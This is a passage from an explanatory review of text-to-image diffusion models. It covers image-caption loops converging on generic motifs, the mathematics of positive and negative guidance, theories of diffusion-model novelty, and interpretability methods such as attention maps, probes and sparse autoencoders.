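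Even if a newer system produces similar pictures, the cause may be different. Mint's *AI makes rewilding look tame* describes work by two geographers at the University of Aberdeen, who asked Gemini, ChatGPT and other chatbots for images of rewilding in parts of Britain. Rewilding means letting land return to a wilder state. All but one of the landscapes had distant hills sloping gently to an open valley with a stream or pool. Ponies and deer were common, but there were no wolves, decay or people. The researchers explain this by pointing to the attractive pictures that conservation groups publish. That may be right, but Hagendorff and colleagues had offered the same sort of explanation for farms, and the geographers did not test the image models separately from any rewriting of the prompts beforehand.

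It is also unclear whether prompt rewriting produced the birds that Wang and colleagues got from GPT-Image-2 for "freedom". Someone could test this by using Sheng and colleagues' method of suppressing the rewriting and checking that it had stopped, then counting the birds again.

### A loop of pictures and captions

GPT-4 rewrote each farm request only once. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) studied what happens when a language model repeatedly supplies new prompts, in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, published in the journal *Patterns*. In each round, Stable Diffusion XL, an open image model, generated a picture from a text prompt, and a second model, LLaVA, described the picture. That description became the prompt for the next round.

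The starting texts were chosen to have little in common. A language model wrote one-sentence scenes from random sets of words, and a program compared the scenes by their embeddings. Over 2,000 steps, the program replaced the scene most similar to its neighbours whenever it found a more unusual one. This left 100 scenes, including one in which someone sitting alone in nature finds an eight-page book in a forgotten language.

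Each scene went through 100 rounds at each of seven temperatures, which makes 700 runs. Temperature controls how randomly LLaVA chooses its words. At 0.1 it mostly picks the most likely next word, while at 1.3 it often picks others.

One run began with a prompt about a prime minister reading strategy documents during a crisis. The first image showed what might be a politician in front of a newspaper. Later ones showed people reading in a library, then a grander library, and finally a luxurious room decorated in red. Each change was fairly small, but nothing in the loop preserved the original request. Once a caption left out the prime minister, Stable Diffusion XL was no longer prompted to draw him.

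Hintze and colleagues measured the change by comparing the embeddings of the texts. For two embeddings u and v, the cosine distance is

1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. By the end, the texts were about 0.85 from where they began at low temperatures and nearly 0.87 at high ones. Temperature had more effect on the difference between one round and the next, which settled at about 0.13 for low temperatures and 0.22 for high ones after some 20 rounds. The captions therefore never stopped changing entirely.

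The runs lost their subjects, which is not very surprising, because a picture can't show that a language has been forgotten and a 50-word caption can't record everything in a picture. More interestingly, runs with different subjects ended up with similar pictures. Stormy lighthouses, cathedral interiors, city streets at night and palatial rooms kept appearing, and Hintze and colleagues called the result "visual elevator music".

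### Attractors

They describe these motifs as attractors, which are states that a process reaches from many starting points and then tends to stay near.

Imagine a loop with only two kinds of picture, lighthouses and everything else. In each round, a picture of something else has a 10% chance of becoming a lighthouse, perhaps because the caption mentions a stormy coast. A lighthouse has only a 0.5% chance of becoming something else. If no run starts with a lighthouse, the share of lighthouses after n rounds is

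p / (p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)ⁿ),

where p is 0.10 and q is 0.005. Out of 100 runs, about 10 show a lighthouse after one round, 85 after 20 rounds, and 95 after 100. The long-run figure would be the same if every run had started with a lighthouse.

In this example, a tendency that affects one picture in ten ends up affecting nearly all of them. A loop can reveal a bias that is hard to notice in single requests, but it also exaggerates how much that bias matters to someone who makes one picture. Stable Diffusion XL may rarely draw a lighthouse for an ordinary prompt, but by round 100 it is probably drawing one because the caption mentions one.

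The imaginary lighthouses last 200 rounds on average before something replaces them, and longer runs of the real loop behaved similarly. Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them* reports that when Hintze and colleagues continued for up to 1,000 rounds, the images became consistent after about 100 but sometimes switched suddenly to another generic motif several hundred rounds later. They did not analyse these runs systematically. A stronger test for attractors would be to change a settled caption slightly, for example by adding a bicycle to the lighthouse, and measure how often the loop returned to its earlier motif.

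An attractor can also be a repeating series of states. *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an earlier loop that started from photographs and often went through cycles, averaging 1.6 to 2.0 per run depending on the subject. In runs that began with a photograph of a toilet, fewer than 40% of the pictures from the tenth round onward still contained one. Fire hydrants declined similarly, but people, elephants, trains and apples did not.

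*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) ran loops based on emotions. From the second round on, the similarity between one image and the next was generally above 0.75, where 1 means the embeddings point the same way. This shows that each loop became stable quickly, but not that different loops reached the same image. A loop that began with an angry face could have settled on a different picture from one that began with a sad face.

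### How many motifs there were, and what changed them

The paper by Hintze and colleagues is best known for claiming that everything converged on 12 motifs. They got this number by grouping the 700 final captions with k-means, which divides a collection into as many groups as the researcher asks for. They chose the number beyond which extra groups made little improvement. This was 12 for all the captions together, but between 14 and 20 for the captions from a single temperature. They read the lower total as a sign that all temperatures lead to the same motifs. The difference also suggests that the method gives only a rough count.

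The groups include lighthouses and cathedrals, but also very broad categories such as sport and action, domestic scenes and food, and natural landscapes and animals. Most unrelated photographs would also fit into a dozen groups like these, so the paper's claim that all runs reached "nearly identical visuals" is too strong. The repeated bridges, lone trees and rooms with three tall windows do suggest real convergence. Comparing the average distance between runs at the start and at the end would measure it more directly.

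The same broad motifs appeared at every temperature, so randomness did not prevent the effect. To test whether the effect depended on the models, the researchers paired each of four image generators with each of four captioning models and ran all 16 pairs from 40 of the starting scenes. The pictures again ended in groups of similar images, with slight differences between pairs.

The captioning model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the text changed from one round to the next, while the image generator accounted for 0.2%, no more than would be expected by chance. The image generator may still have influenced which subjects the loops moved towards, since two loops can change by the same amount each round while one moves towards cathedrals and the other towards beaches.

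The range of models was also narrow. Three of the captioning models belong to the LLaVA family, and at least three of the generators are versions of Stable Diffusion or derived from it. Hintze and colleagues attribute the convergence to deep constraints in the models' architecture in some passages and to their training data in others. They could have distinguished between these explanations by training the same architecture on different pictures. Hintze told Scimex that he thinks the convergence comes largely from the data, because what the images have in common is "what we take pictures of".

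The instructions may have contributed too. In every round, the captioning model had to describe the picture in "vivid, artistic terms", using at most 50 words. This could lead it to describe an ordinary sky as stormy, and the next image would then include the storm. Asking it to list the visible objects and their positions might preserve more of the scene.

Hintze and colleagues acknowledge that the word limit may have strengthened the convergence. They tried a newer generator that accepts much longer prompts, but found they couldn't fairly compare embeddings of short and long texts. Comparing the images instead would avoid this problem, since a picture's size doesn't depend on the length of its caption.

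### From a loop to a culture

The finding drew attention for what it might mean outside the laboratory. Tangermann, in *AI Is Causing Cultural Stagnation, Researchers Find*, quotes Ahmed Elgammal, a computer scientist at Rutgers University, who stresses that the images became bland without any retraining. He thinks the results even suggest that AI systems "are currently operating in this way by default". Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes the endpoints as atmospheric cityscapes, grandiose buildings and pastoral landscapes, but omits the sport and the food.

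The experiment shows that this kind of loop can lose variety without learning anything new. But no people took part, and people don't normally let a model describe and redraw a picture a hundred times without looking at the result. Someone who asked for a prime minister would probably object if the system returned an empty library. Hintze and colleagues think the lack of such corrections may be an important reason the images converged. They note that drawings become simpler when people pass them along a chain, but stay more varied when people can respond to each other.

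The researchers also did not measure culture itself, such as what artists make, what publishers choose or what audiences see. They say only that widespread use of such systems *could* make visual culture more uniform, which is more cautious than the headline. Generated pictures can crowd out real ones on a particular subject. Sheng and colleagues cite baby peacocks, for which attractive but inaccurate AI images came to dominate Google's image results. But that happened because people published the pictures and a search engine ranked them highly, and the loop included neither step. To find out whether generators are making visual culture more uniform, researchers would have to compare published illustrations from before and after the tools became common, including work by artists who don't use them.

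## What the mathematics of diffusion models predicts

Most of the experiments so far changed the text that reached the image model. The denoising calculation is public, so we can also work out on paper what it should do. This is particularly useful for negative weights like the one Swanson used before Loab appeared, because nobody can rerun her program.

### The score and the guidance formula

Think of an image as a point x, with one coordinate for each number in it, and let p(x) be the probability density of images like those in the training data. The score is

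s(x) = ∇ log p(x),

the direction in which a small change makes the image more probable fastest. For a slightly noisy photograph of a pond, it points roughly towards the clean photograph. A diffusion network learns the score indirectly, because the noise it predicts, rescaled and with the sign reversed, is the score for images at that noise level.

Let s(x|c) be the score among images that match a prompt c. Guidance replaces it with

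s(x) + w[s(x|c) − s(x)],

where w is the strength. At 0 the prompt has no effect, at 1 the program uses the prompt's own score, and users of Stable Diffusion often choose about 7.5. A score is the slope of a logarithm, so adding scores corresponds to multiplying densities, and multiplying a score by w raises the density to the power w. The guided score therefore belongs to a density proportional to

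p(x)^(1−w) p(x|c)^w.

By Bayes' rule, this is also proportional to p(x) p(c|x)^w, where p(c|x) is the probability that image x goes with the text c.

### Why strong guidance reduces variety

When w is above 1, the formula gives more weight to images that fit the prompt unusually well. Suppose 40% of the pictures captioned "freedom" show a bird, 30% a crowd and 30% a mountain, and that the three kinds are equally common among pictures in general. When w is 7.5, the formula raises each share to the power 7.5 and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which takes birds from 40% to 81%. A small lead in the captioned pictures could therefore produce a bird most of the time.

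The favoured images are like caricatures in that they exaggerate what distinguishes images matching the prompt from other images. Suppose one property, such as how empty the sky is, follows N(0, 1) across all images and N(1, 0.8) across those matching the prompt, where N(m, v) is a bell-shaped distribution with mean m and variance v. At a strength of 7.5, the formula gives N(3.26, 0.35). The variance is less than half that of the matching images, and the mean is higher than the values of 99% of them.

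*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a more realistic case, in which the images for a prompt form several clusters. It finds that guidance exaggerates what distinguishes each cluster but also pulls the results towards one central image, the one the sampler would produce if the starting noise were all zeros.

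They tested this on an open model, FLUX-Klein-9B. At a strength of 1, the pictures for each prompt split about evenly between two versions, such as a subject facing left or right. They used the same 512 starting grids at each strength. As the strength increased, more of the pictures showed the same version as the central image, though some variety remained. Starting from all zeros damaged some pictures, so they made the central image by removing only the coarse part of the noise.

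This could explain some recurring motifs without reference to the prompt's meaning. Researchers could test this on "freedom" by generating the central image in an open model, checking whether it contains a bird, and counting the birds at several strengths.

### What a negative weight asks for

Setting w to −1 gives a density proportional to

p(x)² / p(x|c).

The score of N(m, v) is (m − x)/v. In the example with N(0, 1) and N(1, 0.8), the guided score is therefore

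2(−x) − (1 − x)/0.8 = −0.75x − 1.25,

which is the score of N(−1.67, 1.33). Only about 5% of all images lie below −1.67, but half of this distribution does. A negative weight thus leads to a region where the network had few training examples.

If the matching images are more alike, with a variance of 0.25, the guided score becomes 2x − 4. It pushes images away from 2, and more strongly the further away they are. The density therefore keeps rising towards both extremes, so no proper distribution exists. In this example, there is no proper distribution whenever the variance is 0.5 or less. A real image has thousands of dimensions, and too little variance in one direction is enough to cause the problem. A single actor's name may well match such a narrow range of pictures.

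The "opposite" also depends on the rest of the training data. Suppose x is brightness and the prompt is "lighthouse". In the first calculation, lighthouse pictures are brighter than average, so the opposite is dark. If the average brightness of all images were 2 instead of 0, the opposite would be centred at 3.67, which is brighter than the lighthouses, even though the lighthouse pictures and the meaning of "lighthouse" would be the same.

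This also differs from asking for any picture that isn't a lighthouse. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that negative guidance should produce images with probability proportional to p(x)[1 − p(c|x)], which removes the matching images and leaves the others. If 5% of images match the prompt in the first example, the remaining images average −0.05, so most are quite ordinary.

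Exact double negation recovers the original distribution, because p² / (p² / p(x|c)) = p(x|c). But a user who sees one result and negates a description of it is negating a different distribution from the one that produced it. Suppose the result is at −1.67 and the images matching its description follow N(−1.67, 0.8). Negating that description gives a distribution centred at 2.78, not at the original 1. A description of a real picture also leaves out most of its details, so Swanson had little reason to expect the second negation to return Brando.

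If a string has no effect on the model, p(x|c) equals p(x) and the formula reduces to p(x). Negating the string is then like giving no prompt, and the result could be any ordinary picture, including a portrait.

### Where samplers depart from the formula

*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) shows that guided sampling does not in general produce the density in the formula. This is because the sampler combines the scores of two noisy distributions at each step, which is different from combining the clean distributions and then adding noise.

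"Classifier-Free Guidance Is a Predictor-Corrector" compares two standard samplers, DDIM and DDPM. DDIM adds no noise after the start, while DDPM adds fresh noise at each step. In one example, all images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, and the images that match the prompt follow one with mean 0 and variance 1. At a guidance strength of 7.5, the guidance formula predicts a variance of 0.24, but DDPM gives 0.14 and DDIM only 0.01. Variety can therefore fall much further than the formula suggests.

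Bradley and Nakkiran assume a positive strength, but one can solve the same sampling equations for w = −1. With exact scores, the earlier examples of negation come out as follows:

| Variance of matching images | Guidance formula | DDIM | DDPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | N(−1.67, 1.33) | N(−1.16, 1.25) | N(−1.25, 1.27) |
| 0.25 | No proper distribution | N(−2.42, 4.00) | N(−4.00, 7.00) |

Both samplers return an image when the formula defines no distribution, but they place it in different locations. About 3 in 100,000 images lie below −4, yet half of DDPM's results do. A real network has almost no training examples there, so the picture would also depend on how the network extrapolates. An update that changed only the sampler could therefore change what a negated prompt produces.

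Strong positive guidance can also have unexpected effects. Pfrommer and colleagues report that *What does guidance do?* (2024) proves that, for certain distributions with sharp edges, stronger guidance pushes results towards the edge of the matching images rather than towards the most common ones.

We don't know how Swanson's unnamed program applied a weight of −1. It may have used w = −1, as in these examples. It may instead have treated the text as a negative prompt and left the main prompt empty. At the usual strength of 7.5, that is equivalent to w = −6.5, which would not give a proper distribution even if the matching images had a variance of 0.8. Or it may have reversed the signs of the embedding's numbers, in which case we can't predict the result from the guidance formula. Given the mathematics, it is unsurprising that a negated prompt produced an odd image, but the mathematics doesn't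 explain why the image was of a woman with red cheeks.

### When negative prompts take effect

Users normally combine a negative prompt with an ordinary one. In *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) recorded where in the picture each word had its effect over 30 denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 2. When "glasses" was part of the ordinary prompt for a picture of a woman, the word acted on her head within the first four steps. Used as a negative prompt, it didn't do so until the eighth. The network handles the two prompts separately, so the negative one can't act on a face until the ordinary one has begun to produce it.

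In an experiment with ten pairs of prompts and ten seeds, the effect of nouns in the negative prompt peaked at about step 5, while that of adjectives such as "ugly" levelled off at about step 10.

A negative prompt can create the thing it names. In one example, the picture had no glasses when there was no negative prompt, but glasses appeared when "glasses" was the negative prompt for only the first three steps. Ban and colleagues call this reverse activation. They explain that subtracting the shape of a tower from a plain sky leaves a tower-shaped mark, much as adding one would, and the network then tends to turn the mark into a tower. If the negative prompt stays on, it keeps cancelling the tower, but if the user switches it off, the tower can develop.

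In tests with five pairs of prompts, the negative prompt pushed the network's ordinary prediction towards the unwanted object. Predictions at neighbouring steps were very similar for most of the process, which would help an early mark to survive. These results support the explanation, but they don't show how often reverse activation happens in ordinary use. The explanation also can't account for Loab by itself, because Swanson's negated text didn't name a woman.

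The timing of a negative prompt matters in practice. In one example, a negative prompt introduced at step 6 needed about four steps to remove an object, while one introduced at step 1 needed about ten. After step 11, it was too late to remove the object. Ban and colleagues then tried removing objects from pictures made with thousands of captions. According to an AI judge, a negative prompt removed the object in about 63% of cases when used throughout, and in 54% when used only from step 5 to step 15. (The paper's caption swaps these figures, as the ratios beside them show.) The shorter use usually kept the rest of the picture closer to the original.

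Other researchers vary the strength during generation. The target in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, p(x)[1 − p(c|x)], implies a strength of p(c|x) / [1 − p(c|x)], the odds that the unwanted thing is present. The strength is about 0.01 when this probability is 1% and 99 when it is 99%. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) warns that when the probability is close to 100%, a small error in estimating it causes a large error in the strength. There is little research on such methods, and *VSF* (2025) cites only three earlier studies.

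People have also used the side effects on purpose. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) builds a list of negative prompts during generation to steer away from conventional pictures. The method relies on early changes persisting through the later steps.

Writing "without" in the ordinary prompt does not subtract anything. *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested this on the open model FLUX-dev by adding "without" and the name of the unwanted thing to the prompt. The score for keeping that thing out, where higher is better, fell from 14.38 to 3.88. In some examples, an object appeared only after these words were added.

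*NegT2IBench* (2026), which tests models on prompts that say what to include and what to leave out, likewise found that the most common failure was drawing something the prompt said to leave out. Replacing Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder with one trained to handle negation raised overall accuracy only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The paper also notes that a negative prompt works without the model interpreting a negation, so a street with no cars produced this way is not evidence that the model understood "without".

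### How a model can make an image it never saw

The guidance formula uses the scores that the network has learned, and a diffusion model can make new pictures only if those scores are slightly wrong. If the network learned the exact score of its training images at every noise level, denoising would always end at one of those images.

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) propose that two limits of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image, produce useful errors. The first, locality, means that the prediction for a pixel depends only on a patch around it. The second, equivariance, means that shifting the input shifts the output equally, so the network treats a patch the same way wherever it appears in the picture.

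Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best possible score under these limits. For each pixel, their calculation compares the surrounding noisy patch u with every patch v in the training images and gives v a weight proportional to

exp(−‖u − √a v‖² / [2(1 − a)]),

where a rises from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image. The pixel then moves towards the weighted average of the patches' central pixels. Early on, many patches have similar weights, but by the end the closest has nearly all the weight. Distant parts of the picture can settle on patches from different training images, and the result is a mosaic.

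The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. A perfect model could return only those two. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the local calculation can return any black-and-white pattern in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it, and there are a huge number of these patterns.

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by giving it and trained networks the same starting noise, then comparing the pictures pixel by pixel. The networks had learned from small images of digits, clothes, everyday objects or faces. The better-fitting version of the theory in each case accounted for a median of 89% to 96% of the variation in pixel values (r² of 0.89 to 0.96). They had to measure the trained networks to set the patch size at each stage, but the theory itself needed no training to make pictures.

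The calculation also reproduced mistakes, including trousers with three legs. Late in the process, the patches were less than about five pixels wide, so a leg could start to form in one part of the picture regardless of how many legs were already there. This is a strong result because the theory predicted particular pictures and their errors, not just an average.

However, the tested networks took no text. Stable Diffusion adds a prompt, a latent space and attention, which lets distant parts of the image affect one another directly. When Kamb and Ganguli compared the theory's predictions with the output of a network with attention, the median r² was only 0.77, though this was higher than the 0.48 for a model that copied training images. Where the theory predicted a jumble of patches, the network often produced a recognisable object. Kamb and Ganguli leave a full account of attention to later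 research. *Analytic Theories of Creativity and Generalization in Diffusion Models*, the abstract of a more recent APS talk on this work, mentions extensions that help to bridge the gap to more powerful models.

### Google's work on smoothing

*On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) offers a different explanation. It argues that networks learn a smoothed version of the exact score, and that this lets them produce points between the training examples. The explanation attracted press attention in July 2026, when Google published a blog post about the research.

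The simplest case has only two training points, −1 and 1. Near the end of denoising, the exact score pulls everything below 0 to −1 and everything above 0 to 1, with a sudden change in between. Training tends to favour functions without such sharp changes, especially when it penalises large numbers in the network. Chen replaces the jump with a gentle slope whose width depends on a number δ between 0 and 1. A point at x then ends at

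x / (1 − δ) if |x| ≤ 1 − δ, and otherwise at −1 or 1, whichever is nearer.

If δ is 0.5, a point at 0.2 ends at 0.4, which is new, while a point at 0.7 still ends at 1. Without smoothing, both would end at 1.

When the training points lie on a line in a higher-dimensional space, the smoothed score still pulls images all the way to the line. Smoothing weakens only the pull towards particular points on it. Chen's experiments with small networks showed similar behaviour on curved surfaces in up to 20 dimensions. When the training points lay on a circle, the new points fell roughly on straight lines between neighbouring training points, forming a polygon that came closer to the circle with more training points.

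The paper calls this "a simplest form of meaningful creativity" and its own setting "vastly simplified". Chen (2026) calls the work an "initial effort" in the blog post *Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models*. The headline of May (2026), *Google thinks maths proves its AI is genuinely creative… but is it?*, attributes a larger claim to Google. The mathematics shows how certain simple models avoid copying their training data, but a new point between two training points is not necessarily creative in the sense that people praise in an artist.

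Locality and smoothing could both contribute to new images. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) lists several other possible causes, including stopping training early and the small number of dimensions along which real data varies. Kamb and Ganguli's theory and Chen's paper suggest how a generator could draw a face that belongs to nobody in its training data. Neither covers text prompts, so they can't explain why a prompt about a logo should produce that face.

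## Looking inside text-to-image models

The theories of locality and smoothing leave out the prompt, so to learn what a network does with a word such as "freedom", researchers have to examine a model that takes text. Anyone who runs an open model can record its activations, the numbers that each part of the network passes on while it makes a picture. For a picture 512 pixels square, one block of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium produces about 1.6 million unlabelled activations at each denoising step. Methods for inspecting them differ mainly in how they turn the numbers into something a person can recognise, and mistakes tend to occur in that step.

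### Pictures from a half-processed prompt

A text encoder works in layers, each of which revises every token's embedding using the tokens around it. The image model normally receives only the last layer's result. In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) instead took the embeddings from an earlier layer, applied the rescaling that normally comes at the end, and had the image model generate a picture from them. The picture gives an idea of what the embeddings represent at that layer.

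They tried this on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a version of CLIP, and on Deep Floyd, whose encoder, T5, learned from text alone. They made pictures from every fourth layer with four seeds each. Ten people and the AI model GPT-4V then answered questions about the pictures, such as whether they showed a particular object. "A cow" came out correctly by layer 8 of 24, "A yellow dolphin" by layer 16, and "A pink snail and an orange donut" only at the last layer. Early layers often produced the right things in the wrong relation. For a cake on a cloud, layer 8 gave a cake decorated with a cloud, and by layer 20 the clouds had become frosting.

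Familiar animals such as the kangaroo appeared as early as layer 8, while rarer ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, mostly appeared only in the top layers. With Deep Floyd, the pictures of rare animals tended to show some animal first, then a mammal, then the right species, whereas with Stable Diffusion the first recognisable picture was already close to the right animal, so results from one encoder may not apply to another. The main figures come only from prompts whose final pictures were all correct, so they describe cases where the encoder works.

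The prompts described objects, animals, celebrities and everyday scenes, not abstract ideas. Suppose someone ran "freedom" through the same procedure and a bird appeared from layer 8 onwards. The encoder might have represented freedom as a bird by that layer, or the image model, which learned to draw from last-layer embeddings, might draw a bird for many kinds of half-processed text. Running "justice" and "economy" with the same seeds would help distinguish these explanations. If they also produced birds at layer 8, the bird would be a default image for half-processed text.

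A picture from layer 8 also shows the combined result of everything the encoder has done up to that point. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) notes that Toker and colleagues did not use their method to show what each part of a layer contributes.

### Which words act where

The embeddings reach the picture through cross-attention. At each position *i* of the image grid, the network adds

aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + …,

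where vₖ is a list of numbers computed from the embedding of word *k*, and aᵢₖ is the share of attention that the position gives to that word. The shares at each position add up to 1. An attention map shows the shares for one word across the picture.

In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced DAAM, a method that combines these shares into a single map per word. A network has many cross-attention layers, which work at different resolutions, and each layer contains several heads that calculate their own shares. DAAM enlarges each head's map for a word to the size of the picture, then adds the maps up over heads, layers and denoising steps.

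To check the maps, Tang and colleagues made pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.0 from 100 photo captions and outlined the named objects by hand. They counted a pixel as belonging to a word if its value was at least 40% of the map's highest value. They then divided the area where the map and the outline overlapped by the total area the two covered. This score averaged 64.8% for 80 common types of object, compared with 20.4% for marking the whole picture. If the two areas are the same size, a score of 64.8% means that about 79% of each lies inside the other. When the researchers shuffled the nouns between captions to get unlikely scenes, the score was still 60.8%.

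They also asked people to rate maps for verbs, adjectives and other words that are hard to outline. Maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives averaged about "good" on a five-point scale. However, the researchers excluded every word and picture that any of the three raters found too abstract to judge, so the ratings don't cover a word like "freedom".

Later methods make similar maps in other ways. ConceptAttention (Helbling and colleagues, 2025) makes them for diffusion transformers, a newer type of network that FLUX uses. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) uses only the attention heads that respond most to the kind of thing the word names, whereas DAAM averages over all of them. Two maps of the same word in the same picture can therefore differ because of the researcher's choice of method.

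A more basic problem is that an attention map may not show which words caused which parts of the picture. The map contains the shares aᵢₖ but not the numbers vₖ that they multiply. Suppose a position gives 90% of its attention to one word and 10% to another, but the second word's numbers are 20 times as large. The second word then adds more than twice as much to the picture, although the first looks dominant on the map. Later layers can also carry a word's effect to other parts of the picture. And because the encoder mixes information between words, the embedding at the position of "hat" may contain information about the monkey wearing it.

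Tang and colleagues considered a more direct test, changing the prompt slightly and seeing which parts of the picture changed, but in their pilot experiments small changes to the prompt altered the picture too much. In a later experiment they held the layout fixed and changed only an adjective, and the whole picture changed, not just the object the adjective described. An abstract word may well affect the whole picture too. A map for "freedom" might be brightest on a bird, but the word could also have produced the sky, the light and the absence of people.

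### Choices the prompt leaves open

A further difficulty is that the prompt contains no word for the bird, so there is no "bird" map to draw. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) studied such details, which the model has to supply itself. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 general prompts such as "a photo of a person", recorded the activations and had a classifier label each finished picture, for example as showing a man or a woman. For every layer and denoising step, they trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the activations. If a probe predicts the label accurately, the activations at that layer and step contain information about the choice.

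The probes generally did better after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers, and best near the middle of the network. In self-attention, each part of the picture draws on the other parts and not on the words. This suggests that the network determines many details not specified in the prompt while fitting the parts of the picture together, a process that DAAM leaves out.

A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Zaleska and colleagues also intervened. They replaced the activations *H* at two to four self-attention layers with

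H + αs,

where *s* is the direction in which the probe separates the options and α sets the strength. They measured how far the resulting mix of people was from a target mix. For gender, the distance fell from 0.564 to 0.087. If the target was an even split, that is a change from about 90% of one gender to about 56%. For race, the distance only fell from 0.558 to 0.266. Retraining the selected layers, instead of pushing their activations, hardly improved the gender balance at all (0.535). The method also needed some help. The researchers tuned the strength for each case, and where the model rarely produced an option, such as old people, they added hints like grey hair to the prompts to get enough examples.

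These tests covered gender, age and race, but the same steps would work for the bird. A researcher could make a thousand pictures from "freedom", label each one as a bird, a crowd or a mountain, and train probes to tell them apart. Pushing the activations from bird towards crowd would show whether the researcher had found the right layers. This could locate the choice of the bird, but not any idea of freedom. All the pictures come from the same word, so the probes won't detect what the network does with that word every time, because it doesn't help tell the pictures apart.

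### When a choice becomes fixed

Attention maps show where a concept appears in a picture but not when during generation it becomes fixed, as Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*. Their method changes the prompt partway through generation. For example, the model starts with "a realistic photo of a person", and at a chosen step the researchers replace this with "a realistic photo of an old person". They then ask a vision-language model whether the person in the finished picture is old. Repeating this with 100 seeds at every step shows how late the change can still make the person look old.

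The researchers tested about 800 descriptions on five models to see how late each could be added to the prompt and still appear in the image. Style, weather, season, time of day and colour had to be added early. Age and gender could be added until about the middle, and accessories generally later still. In Stable Diffusion XL, accessories still appeared half the time when the prompt changed 59% of the way through the generation schedule. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, that point came at 47%, and models of its type generally fixed their pictures earlier. The surroundings also affected the timing. A horse in a living room had to be added sooner than a cat, presumably because the half-made room left less space for something so unusual.

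To measure the effect of adding a concept, the researchers needed pictures that would not contain it otherwise. But a model sometimes included the concept unprompted, as Stable Diffusion 2.1 did with mountains when the prompt asked only for a landscape. The researchers discarded the seeds that did this, and if too few were left, they used the concept as a negative prompt. This suits their purpose, but it removes the cases that matter for studying recurring motifs.

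Someone studying the birds would do the reverse, keeping the seeds for which "freedom" gives a bird and changing the prompt at different steps. If the bird still appeared after a change at step 5 but not after one at step 2, it would have become fixed between those steps. Sammani and colleagues tried removing concepts in this way and found that removal usually stopped working at a much earlier step than adding them did. They rely less on these results because starting with the concept affects everything that follows.

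Sammani and colleagues tested three abstract words: "art", "creative" and "elegant". When "art" or "creative" was in the prompt from the start, the judge agreed that the picture fitted in about 80% of cases. When the word was added partway through generation, agreement fell below 50% at a much earlier point for these two words than for "elegant". However, each word was tested with only one pair of prompts. Three larger judges gave similar answers and a smaller one was stricter. Sammani and colleagues say the answers reflect the judges' own idea of these words. People would also have to rate the pictures to connect the results with what people mean by "elegant".

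### Splitting the activity into features

Probes and prompt switching only find things that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations, doesn't need a list of concepts. Let *x* be the activations at one position of the picture. The first half of the autoencoder calculates a score for each of thousands of features, keeps the *k* highest and sets the others to zero. The second half uses them to rebuild the activations as

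y = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where fᵢ is the score of feature *i*, dᵢ is a list of numbers that belongs to that feature, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts both halves to make the average squared difference between *y* and *x* as small as possible. Since only a few features can be active at once, it pays to have one for each pattern that turns up often, perhaps one for hats and another for red cloth. But nothing in the training refers to meaning, and people have to work out afterwards what each feature stands for.

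In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) applied this to FLUX.1, an open model with 12 billion parameters. At first, more than 99% of the features were dead, meaning they almost never became active. The activations varied far more in some directions than in others, and the autoencoder concentrated on the directions with the most variation. After the researchers evened out the variation across directions, fewer than 30% of the features were dead.

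Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that takes images, labelled the features. For each feature, it received the pictures in which that feature was most active, with the active area coloured blue, and described what they had in common. To score the description, it then judged whether individual pictures fitted it. In one comparison, the autoencoder had 64,000 features, with 64 active at a time. These features generally scored better than individual neurons of FLUX.1, although a few neurons scored extremely well.

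A good score shows that the description fits the pictures, not that the network uses the feature for what the description names. Shabalin and colleagues worry that their labels may follow something as simple as colour. They cite Heap and colleagues, who in 2025 trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. Automated labelling gave those features scores similar to those from trained models, although an untrained network has learned nothing. Patterns in the text or pictures themselves can show up in the activations of any network that processes them. Repeating the FLUX.1 study on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the score comes from these patterns.

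The features also depend on how researchers build the dictionary, the collection of lists dᵢ. Shabalin and colleagues compared their autoencoders with a quicker method that fills the dictionary with examples of activity. The labels scored about equally well, but when the researchers inspected the features, they found that the quicker method mostly gave colours, textures and regions, while the autoencoder gave more objects, such as hats and faces. A researcher who finds no bird feature in one dictionary might therefore find one in another. Every dictionary also misses some activity, and the rebuilt activations typically leave between 10% and 50% of the variation unexplained. If the cause of the bird lies in the unexplained part, looking through the features won't reveal it.

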